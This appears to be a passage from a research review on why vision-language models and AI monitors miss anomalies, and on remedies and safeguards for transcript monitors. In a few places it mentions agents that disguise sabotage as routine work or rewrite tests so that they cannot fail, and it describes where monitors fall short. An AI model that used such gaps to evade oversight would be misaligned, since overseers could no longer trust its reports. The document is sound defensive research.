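*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (Domingos, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) also describes a bias towards normality, this time in models that review footage of crimes. Domingos and colleagues argue that open-ended reasoning strengthens the bias because the model explores the harmless aspects of a scene. Their results only partly support this. On low-quality footage, four reasoning methods made the model worse at naming the type of crime, but all four raised its score for detecting that something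 was wrong, from 40 to between 42 and 52. Their own method, which ends with questions about crime, also scored 52. The score combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show which changed.

### Do monitors miss anomalies because of what they expect?

A serious objection to applying the image results to monitors is that companies tell monitors to look for trouble, while nobody tells a model that the dog may have an extra leg. If a monitor is told to find misbehaviour, "suspicious" may become the expected answer, just as most models reported something atypical in ordinary medical images when asked whether anything was. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found that some monitors reading long transcripts were too ready to suspect harmless ones. The false-alarm rates of a third or more in *AutoMonitor-Bench* also suggest that monitors can be too suspicious.

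The language model judge in *StepShield* missed fewer than 5 per cent of bad runs and flagged fewer than 6 per cent of harmless ones, so a language model can keep both kinds of error low on some tests.

Experiments show that many monitors and verifiers miss a large share of known bad cases, that many flag a large share of good ones, and that the wording of the instructions changes both rates. The experiments have not established why. Monitors may miss anomalies because they have learned what transcripts usually contain, but this is an inference from tests with images and, to a lesser extent, puzzles and patient histories.

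The inference has weak points. Models read text more easily than pictures, and even the worst model corrected only about one misspelled word in 20 when copying a page. An odd step in a transcript also rarely contradicts a fact as fixed as the number of legs on a dog. And an agent that wanted to hide sabotage would make it look like routine work, so a monitor could weigh the weak evidence in the transcript correctly and still answer "normal". Preventing such a miss would take better evidence, such as a record of what the agent's code did when it ran, rather than correcting the monitor's expectations.

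Researchers could test the inference with matched transcripts, as they did with matched pictures. They could put the same file deletion in two transcripts, one where the task calls for deleting the files and one where such a task would normally end by saving them. They would ask the monitor whether each transcript was normal and then, separately, what the agent did at that step. If the monitor reported that the agent had saved the files, it would be making the same error as the model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog. If it described the deletion correctly but had passed the second transcript as normal, it had read the evidence but either gave it too little weight or left it out of the verdict because of how it interpreted its task.

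## What reduces the error?

Researchers have tried better instructions, longer reasoning, larger models, closer views of the image, changes to a model's internal states and further training. None of these eliminates the error, and most raise accuracy by only a few percentage points. The rows in this table come from different tests and different models, so small differences between rows mean little.

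| Remedy | Test | Change in accuracy on atypical images (points) | Effect on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to answer only from the image | VLMBias | +1.9 | No figure |
| Asking the model to double-check | VLMBias | +2.7 | No figure |
| Warning that some images are altered | CounterCount | +4.3 | Little change |
| Warning that the anatomy may be rare | Rare anatomy | +4 to +14 in seven models, −6 in one | Accuracy still higher than on atypical images |
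| Switching reasoning on | CounterCount | +3.8 | No figure |
| Raising the reasoning budget from low to high | Rare anatomy | −1.9 to +1.1 | 0 to 6 points better |
| Letting the model crop and enlarge the image | VLMBias | +1.9 | No figure |
| Supplying a crop or enlargement | PriVE-Bench | +4.5 and +11.8 in two commercial models, −5.7 to +0.5 in six open ones | No figure |
| Showing the ordinary image alongside | PriVE-Bench | −8.0 to +11.4 | Does not apply |
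| Raising attention to the counted parts | CounterCount | +3.3 | No figure |
| Using models trained to point at objects | VLMBias | +19, compared with general models | No figure |
| Training models to decline | Blank and wrong images | Confident answers fell from 45–88 to 3–18 per cent | One model refused 15 per cent of valid images, up from 3 |

Most rows have no figure for ordinary images, and a monitor's operator would need that figure as much as the gain. In a million cases that include 1,000 anomalies, a remedy that raised detection by 10 percentage points would catch 100 more anomalies. If it also raised the false-alarm rate by one percentage point, it would add almost 10,000 false alerts.

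### Warnings and worked examples

The easiest remedy to try is telling the model to look carefully. Vo and colleagues began each question with an instruction to assume nothing from prior knowledge. In a separate experiment, they asked the models to double-check their answers. Neither instruction raised any model's accuracy by more than 4.3 points.

Alzahrani and colleagues were more specific, warning the models that "some images are digitally altered, so counts may be unrealistic" and telling them to count only what they saw. This closed about a tenth of the gap between altered and ordinary pictures. Under Bayes' rule, a model that treated the warning as true should have improved much more, because the warning removes most of the reason to trust the usual count. Either the models gave the warning little weight, or they had no reliable count to replace the usual one.

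The warning about rare anatomy produced larger gains in some models, but accuracy did not improve when Mayer and colleagues instead told the models to act as medical experts and ignore population biases. They also tried letting the models answer "Unsure". On average, the models chose this for 2.5 per cent of the atypical images and 3.1 per cent of the typical ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never chose it. An "Unsure" from these models would therefore not help identify unusual images.

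Worked examples had very different effects on two models. Vo and colleagues showed each model two labelled pictures, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, before asking about a third. They then strengthened the labels by adding that someone had verified them. Finally, they added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs:

| Prompt | o4-mini: correct (%) | o4-mini: expected answer (%) | GPT-4.1: correct (%) | GPT-4.1: expected answer (%) |
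|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2 | 97 | 10 | 80 |
| Two labelled examples | 1.8 | 81 | 25 | 71 |
| Examples with "verified" labels | 2.6 | 78 | 24 | 73 |
| "Verified" examples and the hint | 8.3 | 13 | 61 | 30 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that o4-mini, a reasoning model, distrusted the examples. The last row suggests that the model also had trouble counting. With the hint, it almost stopped giving the usual number, but nearly four out of five of its answers were other wrong numbers.

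The experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1 reached 61 per cent by counting legs or by copying "five" from the example, because it included no ordinary animals. Three quarters of the test animals were five-legged mammals, so a model that ignored the picture and always answered "five" would have scored 75 per cent. A monitor could not use such a hint anyway, because the hint is true only of anomalies and nobody knows in advance which cases are anomalies.

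### Longer reasoning and larger models

Alzahrani and colleagues turned on the reasoning modes of four open models and saw a small average gain. They ran each model only once, with some randomness in its answers, so the results for individual models could change if the test were repeated.

In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues compared answers by how long the models had reasoned. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with length to about 40 per cent and then declined. The bias rate kept falling, so other wrong answers must have become more common. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. But the models chose how long to reason, and one of them, o3, did not reason at all on 36 per cent of the questions. Accuracy may therefore also have declined because the models reasoned longest about the pictures they found hardest.

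Mayer and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the amount of reasoning themselves. They gave three models low, medium and high budgets, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from about 1,000 to 25,000 tokens. Accuracy on atypical anatomy hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 43 per cent on it with both the low and the high budget, while its accuracy on typical anatomy rose from 79 to 85 per cent. A company that tested only typical images would have seen the improvement without learning that it did not extend to atypical ones. Mayer and colleagues argue that reasoning cannot recover information the model never extracted from the image.

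Reasoning seemed to help models count chess pieces. The three reasoning models in the main VLMBias test counted the pieces correctly on 27 to 44 per cent of the altered boards, compared with 9 per cent for the two other models. This may be because pieces on a board are separate and easy to list square by square.

Studies of model size disagree:

| Test | Models compared | Accuracy on atypical images | Expected answers |
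|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 12 to 14 per cent | 59 to 72 per cent |
| VLMBias | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion parameters | 17 to 14 per cent | 53 to 68 per cent |
| Rare anatomy | Qwen3-VL, 2 and 235 billion parameters | 25 to 26 per cent | 62 to 66 per cent |
| CounterCount | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families | Rose with size | Fell with size |
| CounterCount | Gemma-3 family | Fell with size | Rose with size |

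In VLMBias, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model gave about as many right answers as the smaller one. It gave the expected wrong answer more often, and other wrong answers roughly 12 percentage points less often. The higher bias rates of the large models therefore do not mean that they saw less.

CounterCount is the only one of the three tests in which larger models usually did better. Its edits are often large, whereas many of the VLMBias edits are small. Larger models may be better at using clear visual evidence but no better at detecting small details. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different generations of models.

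Increasing model size helped more consistently when the image was blank or wrong. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL gave confident answers about such images 45 per cent of the time with 7 billion parameters, 39 per cent with 32 billion and 28 per cent with 72 billion.

### A closer look at the image

Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini's accuracy rose from 23.2 per cent without tools to 25.1 per cent in ChatGPT, where it could run Python code to crop and enlarge images. Enlarging part of an image should help if a model misses a fifth leg because the leg is small. But the model used its tools on only 29.66 per cent of the questions, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

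Failing to use the tools explains only part of the poor result. On the animal pictures, o4-mini used them for 40 per cent of the questions but got only 3.3 per cent of all the questions right. Even if it used a tool for every question it got right, it would have been right on only about one in twelve of the questions where it used one.

In PriVE-Tools, an extension of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues prepared the crops and enlargements themselves instead of letting the model choose them, and centred them on the part of the image they had altered. They asked the same question with and without the extra view. The views contained no labels or arrows, so they did not give away the answer.

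The two commercial models improved, GPT-5 most with a crop and Claude Sonnet 4 most with an enlargement. The six open models gained almost nothing or got worse. These results use whichever view worked better for each model, which slightly overstates the benefit. A real monitor would also have to find the odd detail before enlarging it. As in the main PriVE-Bench tests, the prompts mentioned the usual fact, which may have made the views less effective.

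The results also depended on the subject. Averaged over the models, crops raised accuracy on everyday objects by 4.4 points. Enlargements of the altered brain scans cut the expected answers by 10.5 points, but only about half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became vague or unusable. For counting, where the error is most common, enlargements lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

Comparison with an ordinary image worked better. Sun and colleagues showed the models the original and altered pictures together, without saying which was which. Seven of the eight models improved, GPT-5 by 7.8 points, while Gemma-3-12B lost 8 points. Results for counting also improved, but with comparison the models became worse at detecting when an object had lost a part.

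### Adjusting and reading a model's internal states

Alzahrani and colleagues had found that models pay less attention to the parts they should count when they answer wrongly. To test whether more attention would help, they changed the scores from which an attention head calculates its weights:

- for image tokens that cover the counted parts, new score = old score + log α
- for all other image tokens, new score = old score + log β

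A head's attention to a token is proportional to e raised to the power of the token's score, so adding log α to the score multiplies the token's share by α before the head rescales all the shares to add up to 1. If the counted parts receive 2 per cent of a head's attention, setting α = 3 and β = 1 raises their share to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.98), or 5.8 per cent. Setting β to 0 hides the rest of the image from that head.

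The researchers tried 12 settings on each of 14 open models. They varied α, β and the number of heads, and chose the heads that already attended most to the relevant area. The best setting for each model raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points on average and lowered the bias rate by 4.0 points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the most accuracy, 5.8 points, and Gemma-4-31B, initially the most accurate model, gained only 0.9.

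Alzahrani and colleagues rightly treat these gains as an upper limit. Taking the best of 12 settings would produce some gain by luck alone. The method also relied on boxes that people had drawn around the relevant parts, which they can't do for an anomaly that hasn't been found. The experiment is better evidence about what causes the error than about how to prevent it.

Another approach uses the model's internal states to predict which of its answers to distrust, without changing the answers. *Mirage Probes* trains classifiers, called probes, to do this. For each question, it collects the model's answers with and without the image. It labels the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers match and are worded similarly, and as not mirage-like if the model says it cannot answer when the image is missing. It also rephrases each question several times and looks for pairs in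 which one version produced a mirage-like answer and the other did not. Both answers in a pair concern the same image, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic.

On these pairs, a simple linear probe was right 72 per cent of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 61 per cent for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A probe that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92 and 77 per cent respectively, but a monitor normally checks one case at a time, without a matching partner for comparison. The labels are also uncertain, because matching answers may only mean that the image was typical.

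### Models trained to point

The largest gain Vo and colleagues found in VLMBias came from three models whose developers had trained them to mark the coordinates of objects in an image. These models were right 36.02 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17.05 per cent for the five commercial models, and their bias rate was less than half as high. On animals with an extra leg, they averaged 56 per cent, while the commercial models averaged 2 per cent.

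The smallest of the three, Moondream-2B, was right on 74 per cent of the animals. For counting questions it produced only a list of points, which ordinary code then counted, so the language model could not replace the total with the usual number.

For the other two models, both called Molmo, pointing was optional. They pointed for 63 per cent of the questions that began "Count the legs" and 39 per cent of those that began "How many legs". Their accuracy was 45 per cent with the first wording and 29 per cent with the second. The wording changed the commercial models' accuracy by about one percentage point.

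Pointing does not always work. On the patterned grids, the three models got an average of only 6 per cent right, worse than the commercial models. Moondream got none of the grids right and fewer than 2 per cent of the game boards. Asking a general model to mark objects is not enough either. In the box-drawing test by Mayer and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B drew the right number of boxes for 58 per cent of the typical images and 18 per cent of the atypical ones.

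### Teaching models to decline

A model can also learn to refuse when an image does not support an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, proposes TIDE, a training method for this.

TIDE has two stages. In the first, the developer trains only the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. The training compares each question with five candidate sets of images, one of which belongs to the question, and gives each a similarity score s between −1 and 1. If s₁ is the score of the right set, the loss is:

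loss = −ln [ e^(s₁/0.2) ÷ (e^(s₁/0.2) + e^(s₂/0.2) + … + e^(s₅/0.2)) ]

A model that ignored the images would give all five sets the same score, and its loss would be ln 5, or about 1.61. If the right set scored 0.4 higher than each of the others, the loss would fall to about 0.43. Ignoring the images therefore raises the loss a lot here, whereas in ordinary training it can raise the loss very little.

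The second stage teaches the model to answer a question when it has the right image and to decline otherwise. It presents each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. This stage trains small sets of additional weights and leaves the language model's original weights unchanged.

The researchers applied the method to ten models in 15 training runs, and confident answers about blank or wrong images fell in every run. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show where the problem remains:

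| Image supplied | Confident answers before training (%) | Confident answers after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Wrong image, different subject area | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Wrong image, same subject area | 37.5 | 24.4 |

A language model judged these answers. Comparison with human labels showed that it counted too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

The same training raised the share of valid images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent. The four runs ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent, and those with the fewest mirages refused the most valid images. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages almost disappeared, but the model refused 44 per cent of valid images and its accuracy on them fell from 53 to 36 per cent.

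Wrongful refusals would matter a great deal in normal use, because nearly all images are valid. If one image in 1,000 were blank or wrong, only about one in 160 of the trained Qwen model's refusals would be justified. A developer can make refusals less likely after training, but this makes mirages more common. In one run, such an adjustment cut wrongful refusals from 29 to 10 per cent, and the mirage rate afterwards was 10 per cent.

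Tests with different training examples show that the method worked by teaching the model to decline mainly the kinds of bad input it had seen in training. Further training on valid images alone raised the mirage rate from 45 to 96 per cent. Adding blank images eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate at 92 per cent for wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images helped little, leaving the rate at 77 per cent. Similarly, the small monitor trained by Yang and colleagues learned to catch mainly the kind of misbehaviour it had seen.

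The first stage may contribute little. On its own, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45 to 73 per cent. In one comparison, the second stage alone did about as well as both stages together. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies to a different version of the first-stage loss, and that version left the mirage rate near its original level in testing.

Simpler methods can also prevent mirages, but they do more harm to performance on valid images. Instructing the model to abstain when the image did not support an answer reduced mirages to 7 per cent, but the model then refused 38 per cent of valid images. Asking it first to classify whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8 per cent but raised wrongful refusals to 71 per cent. A separate filter that compared image and question matched TIDE on mirages for this model, with slightly fewer wrongful refusals.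 But the filtered model answered correctly for only 38 per cent of valid images, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained with TIDE. When the researchers used the method from *Mirage Probes* as a filter, it left twice as many mirages as TIDE's second stage and reduced accuracy more.

This training does not teach a model to count the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog. The picture shows the answer, so declining to give one would also be a mistake. On HallusionBench, which includes images that contradict familiar facts, the trained model did no better than the original.

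### Safeguards around the model

An organisation that uses a monitor may be unable to retrain it, but it can test the monitor and check its reports from outside. Most of the evidence for such safeguards comes from other settings:

| Safeguard | Where it has evidence | Status for AI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or swapped inputs | Questions about images | Proposal only |
| Planted anomalies | Human visual search | OpenAI and Anthropic use them to measure detection |
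| Open-ended description before a verdict | Radiology scenarios, with a related method for verifiers | Proposal only, except for the related method |
| An ordinary case for comparison | Pairs of images | Proposal only |
| Fixed checks for countable facts | Counting in pictures | Proposal only |

The simplest check is a blank-input test, in which the organisation sends the monitor its usual instructions without a transcript. If the monitor replies that the agent's behaviour was normal, it has based its verdict on the instructions alone. The TIDE results suggest that passing this test proves little, because a model can learn to reject blank images and still answer confidently about wrong ones. A harder version would supply the transcript of a different but similar task and ask about a step that it does not contain. Such tests run separately from real cases, so they add no false alarms to them,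 but they can't show that a monitor notices unusual events in a transcript it does receive.

Planting anomalies in transcripts directly tests whether a monitor notices what it doesn't expect. A monitor with a miss rate of m catches n independent planted anomalies in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. If it catches 59 out of 59, a miss rate of 5 per cent or more becomes unlikely, because such a monitor would do this less than 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 catches in a row. These figures apply only to anomalies like the planted ones, so the test set needs a variety of them. It should also include ordinary transcripts with the same actions, such as a deletion that the task called for, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging every deletion.

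Planted anomalies might also help the people who review a monitor's alerts, since they see mostly false alarms. The best evidence is laboratory work by Becker and colleagues, in which planted targets improved the detection of rare ones. The fictitious weapons in airport X-rays are weaker evidence, because they are mainly for training and assessment. A company could let some planted attacks reach its reviewers. This would also measure how many attacks survive the whole process, though it would take some of the reviewers' time.

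A monitor might omit less if it first listed everything notable in a transcript and only then judged whether anything was wrong. Shin's models reported dangerous findings much more often when asked an open question than when given a narrow task. The closest test on agents is the two-step verifier of Andrade and colleagues, but it describes what success should look like before it reads the record, so it does not test this order. The main risk is false alarms. When Mayer and colleagues asked whether anything was atypical, most models described ordinary anatomy that way. In the TIDE comparison, telling models to check first whether the image supported the question caused more wrongful refusals than any other method.

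The paired images of Sun and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a transcript of a similar task that went normally, which it could compare step by step with the transcript under review. But the paired images differed in only one respect, whereas transcripts of two ordinary tasks differ in many harmless ways, and the monitor might report every difference.

Fixed checks avoid the learned prior altogether when a fact can be counted. Moondream's results show both the benefit and the limit of this approach in pictures, where code always counts a list of points correctly but a model still has to produce the list. Logs are easier because code can often read them directly. It can count how many files an agent deleted, how many tests it ran and which outside addresses it contacted, then compare the totals with the monitor's report. If the report lists 40 passing tests and the log contains only 38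 results, the discrepancy is worth reviewing even if the rest of the transcript looks normal. Such a check takes little compute, but it covers only the facts that someone thought to count. For example, it would not detect that an agent had kept all 40 tests but rewritten two of them so that they could not fail.
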